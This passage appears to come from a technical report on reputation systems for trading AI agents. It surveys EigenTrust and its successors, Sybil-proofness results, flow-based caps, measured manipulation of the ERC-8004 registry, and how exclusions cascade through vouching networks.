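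Kamvar and colleagues tested four main strategies, which they call threat models:

- **Lone saboteurs (A).** Malicious peers always send bad files and give good ratings to any peer that does the same. With EigenTrust, about 10 per cent of downloads were bad. Honest error accounts for much of this, since 5 per cent were bad even with no malicious peers at all.
- **A ring (B).** The saboteurs know each other from the start and form a closed chain of high ratings. When they made up 40 per cent of the network, about 87 per cent of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10 per cent with it. Without pre-trusted peers, the ring greatly increased its members' scores.
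- **Camouflage (C).** Ring members send some good files to earn ratings from honest peers. In a network of 53 honest and 20 malicious peers, they did the most damage when half of their files were good, which made 28 per cent of all downloads bad. If they send fewer good files than bad ones, they eventually lose all the trust they have earned.
- **Spies (D).** Some malicious peers send only good files and give all their ratings to accomplices that send only bad ones. For 500 good uploads, this team caused about 5,000 bad downloads, compared with about 2,500 for camouflage.

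The ring failed because no honest peer had reason to trust its members, just as M and N would have nothing without A's 0.1. Camouflage and spies both bring in trust from honest peers outside the ring. Spies are harder to counter because they never send a bad file, so honest peers have no reason to rate them poorly. They exploit the assumption that good suppliers are honest raters.

However, the simulation doesn't clearly show how much the spies help. A team of 40 saboteurs with no spies caused almost as many bad downloads as the mixed teams. Kamvar and colleagues still expect attackers to prefer the spy strategy.

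In the first two experiments, the share of malicious peers ranged from zero to 70 per cent, and EigenTrust still worked well even when most peers were malicious. But these runs assumed that the score managers computed every score correctly. A coalition of 70 per cent could outvote the honest managers, so the result shows only that the formula, rather than the whole system, can withstand such an attack.

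EigenTrust has no defense against a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred downloads. After 99 good files and one virus, the peer's local trust is still 98. Kamvar and colleagues thought this tolerable in networks that mostly traded music and films. It would be much less tolerable for the accounting firm if a payroll agent handled 99 payments correctly and stole the hundredth.

### What the scores leave out

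Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of normalising the ratings. One is that a zero can mean either "unknown" or "bad". P gives N a zero because they have never dealt with each other, while A gives N a zero after three bad dealings out of four. A can therefore withhold support from N but can't warn anyone about it.

The other drawback is that the scores are only relative. If A gave P and M 0.5 each, A rated them equally, but they could both be excellent or both mediocre. The global scores are relative too, because they add up to 1 across the network. In a network of 1,000 agents the average score is 0.001, and it falls as more agents join, so a fixed gate of 0.8 makes no sense. Awasthi and Singh (2016), in *Absolute Trust*, point out that this matters most when every peer that answers a request is malicious. The scores then show which is the least bad, but not that a buyer should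 avoid them all.

### TrustFlow: a score for each topic

EigenTrust is still in use. *EigenBench* (2025) has language models judge which of two other models' answers better fits a written set of values, and uses EigenTrust to combine the judgments. A model's judgments therefore count for more when the other models prefer its answers.

ERC-8004, the blockchain registry standard for agents that trade with each other, has nothing comparable to EigenTrust yet. Xiong and colleagues note that its contract stores feedback but computes no score. The specification leaves rating the reviewers to other services, which don't exist yet.

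EigenTrust's single score would also suit AI agents less well than it suited file-sharing peers, because agents do many different jobs and the peers all did the same one. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) estimates the loss in performance from relying on a single score, using published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. Giving every task to the agent with the best overall average yielded a mean score of 0.743, while choosing the best agent for each app yielded 0.784. The gain is modest, partly because the agents were fairly similar, and Xia and Wang expect it to grow as agents specialise.

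Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, proposes a separate score for each topic. In the simpler of its two versions, the scores within one topic, such as medicine, come from this formula:

*R* = α *M*ᵀ *R* + (1 − α) *T* + *C*

*R* is the list of scores and *M* is the table of dealings on that topic. The number α, set at 0.85, corresponds to 1 − *a* in EigenTrust. *T* replaces the pre-trusted agents with a starting score based on what each agent has published and how people have responded to it. *C* adds evidence from outside the network, such as a reputation on another platform.

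Unlike EigenTrust's table, *M* reflects how often agents use each other, not how well the jobs went. Paid jobs count three times as much. If the accounting agent hires a bad translator twice, the translator's score goes up unless somebody complains.

Complaints enter through a second table. Agents can flag others for spam or malicious behaviour, and the formula becomes:

*R* = α (*M*₊ᵀ *R* − β *M*₋ᵀ *R*) + (1 − α) *T* + *C*

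*M*₊ holds the dealings, and *M*₋ holds the flags, each weighted by its severity and the flagger's own reputation. A can therefore warn others about N, which EigenTrust doesn't let A do. The scores are guaranteed to converge if α(1 + β) is below 1. When α is 0.85, this guarantee requires β to be below about 0.18, so flags can have only a fraction of the weight of dealings. Seliuchenko sets β to 0.15. In his test, severe flags cut the reputation of two malicious agents by 60 to 66 per cent and left the ranking of legitimate agents unchanged.

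Flags also give dishonest agents a way to harm competitors. Seliuchenko says the defence depends on accurate flags. He gives flags backed by a signed record of the agent's response six times the weight of others, but reports no test with false flags.

The second version of TrustFlow replaces the fixed list of topics with a vector of 384 numbers that describes each agent's reputation. An interaction about medicine mainly passes on the medical part of an agent's reputation. A language model represents the meaning of a search query as a vector of the same form, so a search for medical help finds agents whose reputation vectors are similar to the query's.

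Seliuchenko tested this version with 50 agents in eight fields. For each of ten search queries, he counted how many of the top five agents worked in the right field. Without an attack, 39 of the 50 results were in the right field (78 per cent). Under the most damaging attack, in which two medical agents boosted each other, the number fell by only two, to 37 (74 per cent).

The measure also doesn't distinguish honest agents from dishonest ones. It counts a dishonest finance agent as a correct result for a finance query, which may be why a ring of five finance agents raised the share to 80 per cent. The rankings are better evidence of resistance. Two malicious agents ranked only 39th and 42nd out of 50, despite making 148 outgoing links, more than twice the number of dealings with readable content in the whole network.

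### MG-EigenTrust: linked topics and deposits

Separate scores each rest on less evidence. An agent with 40 dealings spread evenly over eight topics has only five in each. Xia and Wang found that borrowing evidence from related topics to make up for this can fail badly.

Xia and Wang's method takes a weighted average of an agent's results, in which results from related skills count for a tenth as much as results from the skill in question. If an agent has never done a phone task, its average for phone tasks consists entirely of results borrowed from other skills, so the low weight makes no difference. One perfect result in note-taking gave an attacker a perfect estimate for phone tasks, and all the phone tasks then went to the attacker, which couldn't do them. Xia and Wang could stop this by refusing to borrow results for agents with no direct record, though an attacker can get around that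 rule with some effort. The rule also denies borrowed results to honest agents that are new to a skill, which need them most.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, link topics differently. Their MG-EigenTrust runs EigenTrust separately within each topic:

*t* = (1 − α) *C*ᵀ *t* + α *p*

Here α is EigenTrust's *a*, the chance of a jump. The change is in *p*. There is no fixed set of pre-trusted agents, and the method keeps recalculating each agent's share of *p* in proportion to:

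η × deposit + (1 − η) × Σ(similarity × score in the other topic) × exp(−β × variance)

The deposit is money the agent stands to lose, and η sets how much weight it gets relative to the agent's record on other topics. A score from another topic counts more if that topic is similar. The last factor shrinks when an agent's scores vary a lot between topics. It is meant to penalise agents that behave well on one topic in order to cheat on another, but it would also penalise an honest agent that is excellent at translation and mediocre at coding. The scores are guaranteed to converge only if the links between topics aren't too strong.

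Separately from the scores, an agent loses deposit money when there is verified proof that it has cheated.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 agents working on five topics. The attackers first wrote good code and praised each other, then moved into security reviews and did bad work. An earlier check used a simpler attack within one topic. The success rates were:

| Method | Attack within one topic | Attack across topics |
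| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 14% | 22% |
| EigenTrust without pre-trusted agents | 23% | not reported |
| EigenTrust with pre-trusted agents | 4% | 38% |
| Separate EigenTrust for each topic | not reported | 22% |
| MG-EigenTrust | not reported | 3% |
| MG-EigenTrust without loss of deposits | not reported | 33% |

With pre-trusted agents, ordinary EigenTrust did very well within one topic, as it had in 2003. Across topics it did worse than choosing at random, because the attackers' reputation for coding carried over to security reviews.

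MG-EigenTrust's advantage came almost entirely from the deposits. Removing either the similarity weights or the check for uneven behaviour left the success rate at about 3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues point out that code writing and code review are closely related, so an attack across unrelated topics would be a better test of the weights.

Confiscating a deposit requires proof of bad work, and the simulation assumes that proof is available. When only a quarter of the bad jobs produced proof, the attack succeeded 9 per cent of the time and still made a small profit. When half did, the attackers lost money. Proof may be feasible to get for code that fails a test, but would be much harder to get for a clumsy translation.

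The method also detected 95 per cent of attackers, but its false-positive rate was 55 per cent. On the usual definition, that means it flagged more than half of the honest agents, so a buyer that refused to deal with flagged agents would turn these honest agents away. Zhang and colleagues say the method isn't ready for real use and would need better thresholds, an appeals process and human oversight of serious penalties.

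## How colluding agents and false identities inflate scores

EigenTrust and its successors make false praise less effective, but they can't stop anyone from filing it. The basic method is the *collusion ring*, a group of agents that rate each other highly regardless of conduct, like M and N in the worked example. A ring of separate operators is hard to run because members may want a share of the profit or start to cheat each other. One operator can avoid this by controlling every member itself through Sybil identities. This requires only new names, which cost very little in an open registry.

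False reports can also lower a competitor's score. If a buyer picks whichever of two translators has the higher score, taking five points off the rival works as well as gaining five. *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems* (Seuken, Tang and Parkes, 2010) gives an example from BarterCast, a system that tracks how much file-sharers have contributed and consumed. When two users report different amounts for the same exchange, BarterCast uses the larger one. Jack has done 2 units of work for Kim but reports 5. A third user then sees Jack's score rise from 0 to 3 and Kim's fall from 0 to −3.

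Their remedy is to ignore all reports from the agents competing for a job. If three translators bid for the Polish invoices, the accounting agent would ignore every rating those three have filed. This loses very little information in a large network. With 50 candidates drawn at random from 100,000 users, the method keeps more than 99.9 per cent of the information about each candidate's net contribution.

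Jack can no longer slander Kim under his own name, but he can do it through a Sybil identity that isn't bidding. *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) describes an attack of this kind, in which the false identity first does some real work for the buyer to make its reports believable, then claims that Kim has consumed a lot of work.

### What theory rules out

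Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that *symmetric* scores can't be safe from Sybil identities. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are. A plain average is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust without its pre-trusted peers.

The proof works by duplicating the network. Suppose a network has 1,000 agents, and an attacker creates 1,000 Sybil identities that copy it, including every rating. Each real agent now has a copy in exactly the same position, and a symmetric score must give both the same value. The attacker therefore controls a copy of the highest-scoring agent, with the same score. Only trivial scores avoid this, such as one that gives every agent the same number.

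A scoring method can prevent this by measuring trust from a particular starting point, such as the reader's own dealings or a set of pre-trusted agents. The copied network then scores nothing, because no trust flows into it from that point. Cheng and Friedman showed that some asymmetric scores based on flows of trust are Sybil-proof, meaning that no false identity can score higher than its owner.

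That is enough for a search engine, where the owner of a website wants a high rank for that one site and doesn't care how the fake sites linking to it rank. It isn't enough where each false identity can use its own score to get something. Seuken and Parkes studied networks of this kind, in which agents work for each other without payment and favour those that have contributed most. Suppose Alice has exchanged work with Jack and gives some weight to his reports. The argument then goes:

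1. Kim, a stranger to Alice, does a job for Jack, and Jack reports it. Kim's score with Alice rises far enough for Alice to do a job for her.
2. Jack invents a user called Sam and files the same report about him.
3. All that Alice knows about either of them is what Jack reported. If names don't affect the score, Sam must get the same score as Kim.
4. Alice does a job for Sam, which really benefits Jack. Once Sam's credit is used up, Jack invents somebody else.

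Never letting a single report help a stranger would block the first step, but the system would then do little for newcomers with one satisfied customer. The theorem also assumes that agents with no dealings don't affect others' scores, and that agents gain nothing by misreporting real dealings. Under these conditions, Seuken and Parkes concluded, an attacker can always get work from others without giving anything in return.

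Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, disputed the claim of "no cost". Alice listens to Jack only because he once did real work for her, so that work counts toward the cost of the attack. Seuken and Parkes accepted the correction, according to a footnote in the paper. Once the earlier work is included, their conditions no longer guarantee an attack with an unlimited return.

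Jack's return then depends on whether adding more Sybil identities lowers the scores of the ones he already has. Suppose he did 10 units of work for Alice, and one Sybil identity can get only 5 units from her. If each new identity leaves the others' scores unchanged, 100 of them get 500 units for the same 10. BarterCast's scores have this property, and Stannat and colleagues prove that such scores allow unlimited gains. If the 100 identities instead have to share the credit that one would get, Jack never receives more than 5 units, however many he creates.

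They turn this into a list of conditions under which the return stays finite. If one party vouches for several agents side by side, those agents together must have no more credit than one of them would have alone. The credit along a chain of identities that vouch for each other must add up to a finite total. Many scores based on random walks, including PageRank, meet these two conditions.

The result has three limitations. A finite return can still be a thousand to one. Honest agents also lose out, since ten good translators whom Jack honestly recommends have to share credit just as ten fake ones would. Finally, the proof covers scores, not the work that agents get with them. Scores in the personalised version of PageRank can't exceed 1, but an attacker and a single Sybil identity with very heavy links to each other can still extract far more work than they contribute.

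### Capping a ring by its links to honest agents

A *maximum-flow* score treats every trust link as a pipe with a limited capacity. A stranger's score is the largest amount that could flow to it through the network from the agent checking the score. Flow can reach a ring of colluding agents only through links from honest agents to its members, so no member's score can exceed the combined capacity of those links.

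*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives an example in which honest agents have two links to a colluding ring, each with a capacity of 10, so no more than 20 units of trust can flow into the ring. The limit stays at 20 even if the ring's members set the links among themselves to 1,000 or create thousands of new identities. To raise it, they have to persuade another honest agent to trust one of them, or persuade one that already does to trust them more.

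When maximum flow is used as an ordinary score, however, it has the weakness that Stannat and colleagues describe. If Alice's only link to Jack has a capacity of 10, no identity behind Jack can score above 10, but a hundred of them can each score 10. A buyer who computes each score separately will see a hundred moderately trusted strangers. The ring's total score is capped only if its members have to share the capacity, so that what one uses is unavailable to the rest.

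SumUp, which Tran and colleagues designed for online voting in 2009, limits fake votes by collecting votes through a network of trust links. Each vote on an article uses up capacity on the links it crosses to reach the vote collector. Most links can carry only one vote, but links close to the collector can carry more because many honest votes have to pass through them. The number of fake votes that get through is then roughly limited to the number of links between honest users and attackers. For example, an attacker with 1,000 accounts but only three such links gets about three votes.

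AgentValve applies the same principle to payments between AI agents. Suppose an accounting agent trusts a payroll agent up to $60, and the payroll agent trusts a translator up to $50. The accounting agent can then pay the translator $40, and the system reserves $40 on both links until the accounting agent files a report. If the report is good, the system releases the reserved capacity and gives the accounting agent a new direct link of $40 to the translator. If it is bad, the system permanently removes the $40 from both links. At any moment, honest agents can lose at most the total capacity of their links to dishonest ones.

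A malicious buyer could exploit this by paying honest sellers and falsely complaining every time, which would destroy trust between the honest agents along the route. AgentValve limits the damage by capping the length of routes. If a route can have at most four links, each dollar the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most three dollars of capacity between them.

New sellers can buy their first link with a non-refundable fee. A $40 fee buys a $40 link, so a seller that cheats its first customer out of $40 only recovers its fee. These first links come from agents that the system assumes are honest, much like EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the honest agents' exposure stayed within the limit. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which is acceptable for a $40 translation but not for a service that charges a cent per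 request.

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse designed MeritRank (2022) to limit what attackers gain, since they accept that some attacks will succeed. They conjecture that no reputation system can be generally applicable, work without trusted parties and resist Sybil identities all at once. MeritRank reduces trust with each step away from the agent reading the scores, and also for groups that this agent can reach only through a single other agent.

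If trust falls by a fifth at each step, a chain of Sybil identities behind Jack can't have more than four times his own trust in total, however long the chain is. But decay also reduces trust in honest agents. A good translator five steps away keeps only about a third of the trust it would have had without decay. A small honest firm whose agents have only one outside customer looks just like Jack and his Sybil identities, so a decay setting strict enough to suppress them also suppresses the firm.

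### ERC-8004 and its three registries

The ERC-8004 standard has no such cap. Each blockchain has its own copy of the three registries:

- The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it.
- The *reputation registry* stores reports. Each report has a number, up to two free-text tags that state what the number measures, and optionally a link to a file with more detail.
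- The *validation registry* is for independent checks, such as a third party running the same job again. Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of it on the blockchains they studied.

Any account can file a report on any agent, except those of the agent's registered owner and authorised operators. An operator can therefore praise its own agent from a new account. Reporters can withdraw their reports, and anyone can attach a reply, for instance to show that the seller gave a refund. But a reply doesn't change the average, so it helps only if the buyer's agent reads it.

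Xiong and colleagues collected all registrations and reports on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch of the standard on each to 13 May 2026. They set four conditions that a score has to meet before anybody can rely on it:

1. The reports it combines must measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A minority of dishonest reporters must not be able to move it wherever they like.
3. Each report must reflect a real dealing that others can verify.
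4. Manipulating it must cost more than the manipulation brings in.

They concluded that ERC-8004 met none of them. These are their main figures:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that filed them (reviewers) | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reports without evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
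| Reports from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with a flagged report | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no valid report | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The standard deliberately lets developers record anything from star ratings to response times, so an average over all reports can be meaningless. On Base, 732 reports gave an agent's revenue in dollars, with a mean of about 1,640. If a translator had nine ratings of 80 and one revenue report of 1,640, its average would be 236. Averaging only reports with the same tag doesn't reliably solve this. Under the tag "review", some people on Ethereum rated from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, so a 4 could mean very good or terrible.

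There is very little evidence of real dealings, as hardly any reports mention a payment or a task. Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had made payments without mentioning them, by looking for transfers of USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, in the form used by x402, a protocol for automatic payments. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had made one. Some of the others may have paid from a different account or in another currency, or used a free service, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the missing payments.

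The few reports that cite a payment are no more reliable. On Base, 92.6 per cent of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among reports with no evidence. Nobody checks the payment details in a report, so a reviewer can make them up.

Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of a false report with the earnings of agents on Base whose income they could trace. The median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one false report. This comparison is rough, because $0.70 is all of the agent's traceable income, and an attacker gains only the extra business that a better score brings. But each report costs only a quarter of a cent, so an attacker doesn't need much extra business to cover the cost.

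### How a few false reports move an average

Suppose an agent has *n* reports with an average of *m*, and it wants to reach a target *t*. If the highest possible rating is *v*, the number of top ratings it needs is:

*k* = *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (*v* − *t*)

If an agent has 20 ratings that average 80, its operator has to file 20 × (90 − 80) / (100 − 90) = 20 false ratings of 100, the maximum, to raise the average to 90. This would cost about $1.10 on Ethereum and 5 cents on Base.

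If ratings have no upper limit, one is enough. Its value has to be:

*x* = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

For the same agent, this is 21 × 90 − 20 × 80 = 290. ERC-8004 accepts values up to 10³⁸, so it would accept a rating of 290. A long honest record gives no protection, because a larger false rating can outweigh it.

Most agents have far fewer than 20 ratings. The average rated agent had two on Ethereum, about seven on BNB Smart Chain and about four on Base. Even with each rating capped at 100, the median agent on each chain needed only one false top rating to reach a score of 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer.

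The same averaging lets false ratings lower a score. Suppose a good translator has 20 ratings that average 95, and some buyers require an average of at least 90. One false rating of 0 lowers the average to 90.5, and a second lowers it to 86.4. A rival that has never bought anything from the translator can therefore cut it off from those buyers for 11 cents on Ethereum, or about half a cent on Base. The translator then needs eight perfect ratings to get back to 90, all from buyers with a lower minimum or none.

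When the gate is high, slander has more effect than praise. With a gate of 90, a rating of 100 is only 10 points above the gate and a rating of 0 is 90 points below it, so it takes nine perfect ratings to offset one false zero. A buyer that raises its gate for safety therefore makes it easier for others to decide whom the buyer may deal with.

If ratings have no lower limit, an attacker can lower an agent's score as much as they like. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 reports with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

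### How the Sybil reviewers were found

Blockchain accounts don't come with names, so Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers by where their first coins came from. A new account usually can't file a report until somebody has sent it coins to pay the network's fees. They looked up who first sent coins to each reviewer, then who first sent coins to that sender, and so on back to the original account. They counted reviewers who traced back to the same original account as one group, even if it had funded them on different blockchains.

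This can flag innocent people. Many users buy their first coins on an exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account. Xiong and colleagues leave out funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they describe no similar exception for exchanges. The same problem could arise with a platform that gives new users starter coins, or a company that funds 20 purchasing agents that each buy and rate real services. It would be fair to count the company's agents as one rater, but their ratings aren't fake.

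The method can also miss attackers. One operator on Base funded 80 reviewers through a smart contract, which the main method ignores. Xiong and colleagues found them by separately checking who had triggered the payments. Each reviewer rated ten agents 100, and 79 of them never did anything again. An attacker who knows about these checks could fund each account through a different exchange.

Such behaviour supports the idea that many of the flagged accounts belong together, but their aim is less clear. On Ethereum, the aim looks like promotion. The flagged reports raised the median agent's score by 11 points, among agents whose scores could still be computed without them. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged reports lowered the median agent's score by 9 points. One group of 20 reviewers there filed 21,863 reports on 312 agents, and nearly three-quarters of these gave a rating of 70. That looks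 more like a script repeating the same middling rating than a ring promoting its members.

The percentages should therefore be read as the share of reviewers who may not be independent, rather than the share of proven cheats. Xiong and colleagues write of "candidate" campaigns. Even on this reading, the data has little value as a trust signal. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged accounts produced 96 per cent of all reports, and a buyer can learn little from a score based on so few sources, whether or not those accounts meant to deceive.

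### Leaving the filtering to readers

An early Ethereum draft of the specification warned that Sybil identities could inflate the reputation of fake agents. The standard would make reports public in a common format, and other services were expected to rate the reviewers. The live version requires anyone who asks the registry for an average to state which reviewers to include. Under this design, an accounting agent that averages everyone's reports is misusing the registry.

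This has some merit, since no list of reviewers would suit every buyer. But it leaves the accounting agent to decide whose judgment to trust, a task that PGP also gave its users, who rarely did it thoroughly. The services meant to help don't exist yet, and Xiong and colleagues point out that these services would have to use the same reports, most of which lack evidence and a common scale.

They recommend several changes to the standard:

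- Each tag should have a fixed unit and range, and one tag should serve as the standard overall rating.
- The registry should offer a median or a trimmed mean (which leaves out the most extreme values), and limit how much any one reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base filed 1,181 reports on a single agent.
- Every report should refer to a payment or task that others can verify. Failing that, the registry should at least show how many reports have such evidence.
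- Influence should cost something, for instance through a deposit that a reviewer loses if a dispute shows the report to be false.
- The registry should group reviewers by funding source or verified identity and cap the influence of each group. The ban on rating one's own agent should cover the whole group.
- A standard test should separate working agents from placeholders.

They haven't built or tested any of this, but they sent their findings to the team behind the standard and took its comments into account.

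### How much the defences would help

Requiring raters to prove they have dealt with an agent would probably do more to prevent slander than false praise. To file two false zeros against the translator, a rival would first have to buy two jobs from it for $80, and the translator would keep the money. Members of a ring can praise each other by passing the same $40 around and paying only the fees. A marketplace could make this more expensive by taking a percentage of each payment, but it would charge honest buyers too.

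The first draft of the standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), used a different kind of proof, in which an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to report on it. This keeps out rivals who never bought anything, without anyone having to check payments. But a dishonest agent can authorise as many of its own Sybil identities as it likes, and the live version has dropped the requirement.

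A median limits the effect of the rating of 290, because one extreme value counts no more than any other. To control a median completely, an attacker needs about as many false reports as there are honest ones. That would be difficult if the agent had 1,552 honest reports, but if it had only four, five false reports would be a majority and would cost less than a cent and a half on Base. A median also doesn't protect against 50 fake customers who all give an ordinary-looking 95.

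Deposits make both praise and slander more expensive, and they accounted for nearly all of the protection in the MG-EigenTrust simulation. But somebody has to decide which reports are false, just as somebody has to decide which work is bad. Deposits might also deter honest reviewers. An accounting firm gains little from reporting on a $40 job, and has even less reason to if a dispute could cost it $5. Charging for new identities has a similar drawback, since honest newcomers also have to pay.

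Personal scores have the best theoretical support. They avoid Cheng and Friedman's impossibility result, and with a shared capacity they limit what a whole ring can take. But they need a dense network of real dealings between agents, which doesn't exist yet. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found that about 95 per cent of registered agents in Ethereum data up to 9 June 2026 had no reviewers. Only 35 had more than four reviewers, and agents rarely rated each other.

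Ethereum's fees are relatively high, and OB-David points out that there is more activity on Base and that most dealings between agents happen off the blockchain. But a buyer's agent can follow only the links it can see. It would find no chain of trust leading to most of the agents on Ethereum, so it would have to rely on a deposit or a small trial job, or refuse to deal with them.

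## How one exclusion leads to others

When buyers exclude an agent, the effects can reach other agents that nobody has complained about. Buyers may stop counting the excluded agent's endorsements, so agents it vouched for no longer qualify (lost support). The excluded agent also gets no more jobs in which to prove itself, and agents that relied on it for work may lose their chances too (lost evidence). Finally, distrust of the excluded agent can spread to agents linked to it (spread distrust).

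### Lost support: ten agents in a ring

Ten agents, numbered 1 to 10, stand in a ring, and each vouches for the two beside it. The gate admits an agent only if it has two vouchers, meaning agents that vouch for it, and both have passed the gate themselves. At first everyone passes. Then buyers exclude agent 1:

| Round | Agents that fall | Agents left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 and 10 | 7 |
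| 2 | 3 and 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 and 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 and 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 |

In round 1, agents 2 and 10 each have one admitted voucher instead of two, so they are removed. That leaves agents 3 and 9 with one voucher each, and the exclusions continue around both sides of the ring until they reach agent 6. Nine agents are now excluded, although their work is as good as before. Readmitting agent 1 wouldn't bring them back, because agents 2 and 10 would still be one voucher short.

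If the gate requires only one voucher, no other agent is excluded, because agent 3 still vouches for agent 2 and agent 9 still vouches for agent 10. However, a dishonest agent then needs only one agent willing to vouch for it to get in.

Another remedy is an independent anchor, such as an auditor that checks every agent itself. Suppose the anchor vouches for all ten agents and the gate requires two of three vouchers. If buyers exclude agent 1, agent 2 still has agent 3 and the anchor, so the exclusion doesn't spread. If buyers exclude both 1 and 3, agent 2 has only the anchor left and is excluded too. Agents 4 and 10 each keep one neighbour and the anchor, so no more agents are excluded.

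This works only while the anchor keeps its standing. If the anchor loses it before any of the ten agents has been excluded, all ten remain at first because each has two neighbours, but the next exclusion removes the whole ring.

Under GnuPG's rule of three marginal signers, losing one signer can similarly lead to losing others, but only for one user at a time. When every buyer shares the same gate, the exclusions can affect all of them at once.

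The collapse also depends on what buyers take an exclusion to mean. If they excluded agent 1 for selling praise, its vouchers are the first thing to discard. If they excluded it for poor translations, they have learned little about whether it judged agents 2 and 10 well. In that case, a registry could keep counting agent 1's earlier vouchers and refuse new ones, and the ring would survive.

### Why spare vouchers matter

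The ring's collapse is a small example of what network theorists call *k*-core pruning. The *k*-core of a network is the largest part in which every member has at least *k* neighbours within that part. To find it, one removes every member with fewer than *k* neighbours, then every member who has dropped below *k* as a result, and repeats this until no more can be removed. The whole ring is a 2-core until agent 1 leaves, after which pruning removes all the other agents.

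The ring is so fragile because each member has only the minimum number of vouchers. In *k-core (bootstrap) percolation on complex networks*, Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and Mendes use "corona" for the members with exactly *k* neighbours in the core, the fewest a member can have and stay in it. An agent in the corona drops out as soon as it loses one of these neighbours, and any neighbours that are also in the corona then drop out too. The paper shows that removing a single member at random can cause a vast region around it to collapse. A registry could assess how exposed its agents are by counting those with exactly the minimum number of vouchers and checking how many of them depend on each other.

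Stricter gates also change the way a network fails. According to the 2016 review *Explosive transitions in complex networks' structure and dynamics*, the core of a random network disappears gradually if *k* is 1 or 2 but abruptly if *k* is 3 or more. In the abrupt case, the core is still large just before it vanishes. *Critical dynamics of the k-core pruning process* (2015) finds that near that point, each removal causes about one further removal on average. An abrupt collapse could therefore look minor for many rounds.

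### Watts's cascade condition

Some gates depend on the share of an agent's vouchers that have lost admission, rather than on the number that remain. Watts (2002) studied a rule of this kind in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* to explain fads, the spread of new technologies and other choices that people copy from each other. Each member of a random network has *k* neighbours and a threshold φ. It switches once at least a fraction φ of its neighbours have switched, and it never switches back. In a network of agents, switching would mean losing admission.

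Well-connected agents fare very differently under a gate that requires a fixed number of vouchers and one that limits the share they can lose. An agent that has 20 vouchers and needs two can lose 18 of them without being excluded. If it is instead excluded when 18 per cent of its vouchers have been excluded, losing four is enough.

Watts calls a member *vulnerable* if a single switched neighbour is enough to make it switch, which requires φ ≤ 1/*k*. With a threshold of 18 per cent, members with five or fewer neighbours are vulnerable. One exclusion can start a very large cascade only if vulnerable members form a connected cluster that extends through the network. This happens when:

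Σₖ *k*(*k* − 1) ρₖ *p*ₖ > *z*

Here *p*ₖ is the share of members with *k* neighbours, ρₖ is the chance that such a member is vulnerable, and *z* is the average number of neighbours.

The formula describes what happens along one link from an excluded agent. Well-connected agents are at the end of more links, so the chance that the link leads to an agent with *k* neighbours is *k* *p*ₖ / *z*. That agent is excluded with probability ρₖ, which exposes its *k* − 1 other neighbours to an excluded voucher. Multiplying these three quantities and summing over all *k* gives the average number of new exposures per exposure. A large cascade is possible if that number is above 1.

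For a random network with a threshold of 18 per cent, the formula gives:

| Average number of neighbours | New exposures per exposure |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 1.73 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

Exclusions are most likely to cascade when agents have a moderate number of links. With very few links, an exclusion cannot spread far, and with many, most agents can lose a voucher without being excluded themselves. A young network that adds links may therefore become less safe before it becomes safer.

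### Why a stable network can suddenly fail

Near the upper end of the danger zone, a network can absorb hundreds of exclusions and then collapse after one more. Most agents there have too many neighbours for one loss to matter, so nearly every cascade stops at once. But if an exclusion hits the remaining connected cluster of vulnerable agents, or an agent next to it, the whole cluster is excluded. Agents that could have withstood the loss of one voucher then lose several and are excluded too.

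Watts simulated this in a network of 1,000 members with about six neighbours each. Only one of 1,000 random shocks set off a large cascade, which spread through the whole network. Nothing distinguished that shock from the other 999 in advance. So even if all of a registry's past exclusions have been harmless, the next one may not be.

Large cascades are possible in more networks when members have different thresholds. When members have different numbers of links, the network is more stable against random shocks, but its best-connected members are more likely to trigger a large cascade. Near the limits of the conditions that allow large cascades, a member with 50 neighbours in a network where the average is five is roughly ten times as likely as an average member to trigger one. If agents came to rely on a few popular vouchers, excluding one of them would deserve much more care than excluding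 a translator with three customers.

In Watts's model, links run both ways and form at random. Vouching is often one-sided, and agents in the same trade probably cluster, so the model's exact numbers wouldn't apply to a real registry.

### Lost evidence: the hot stove effect

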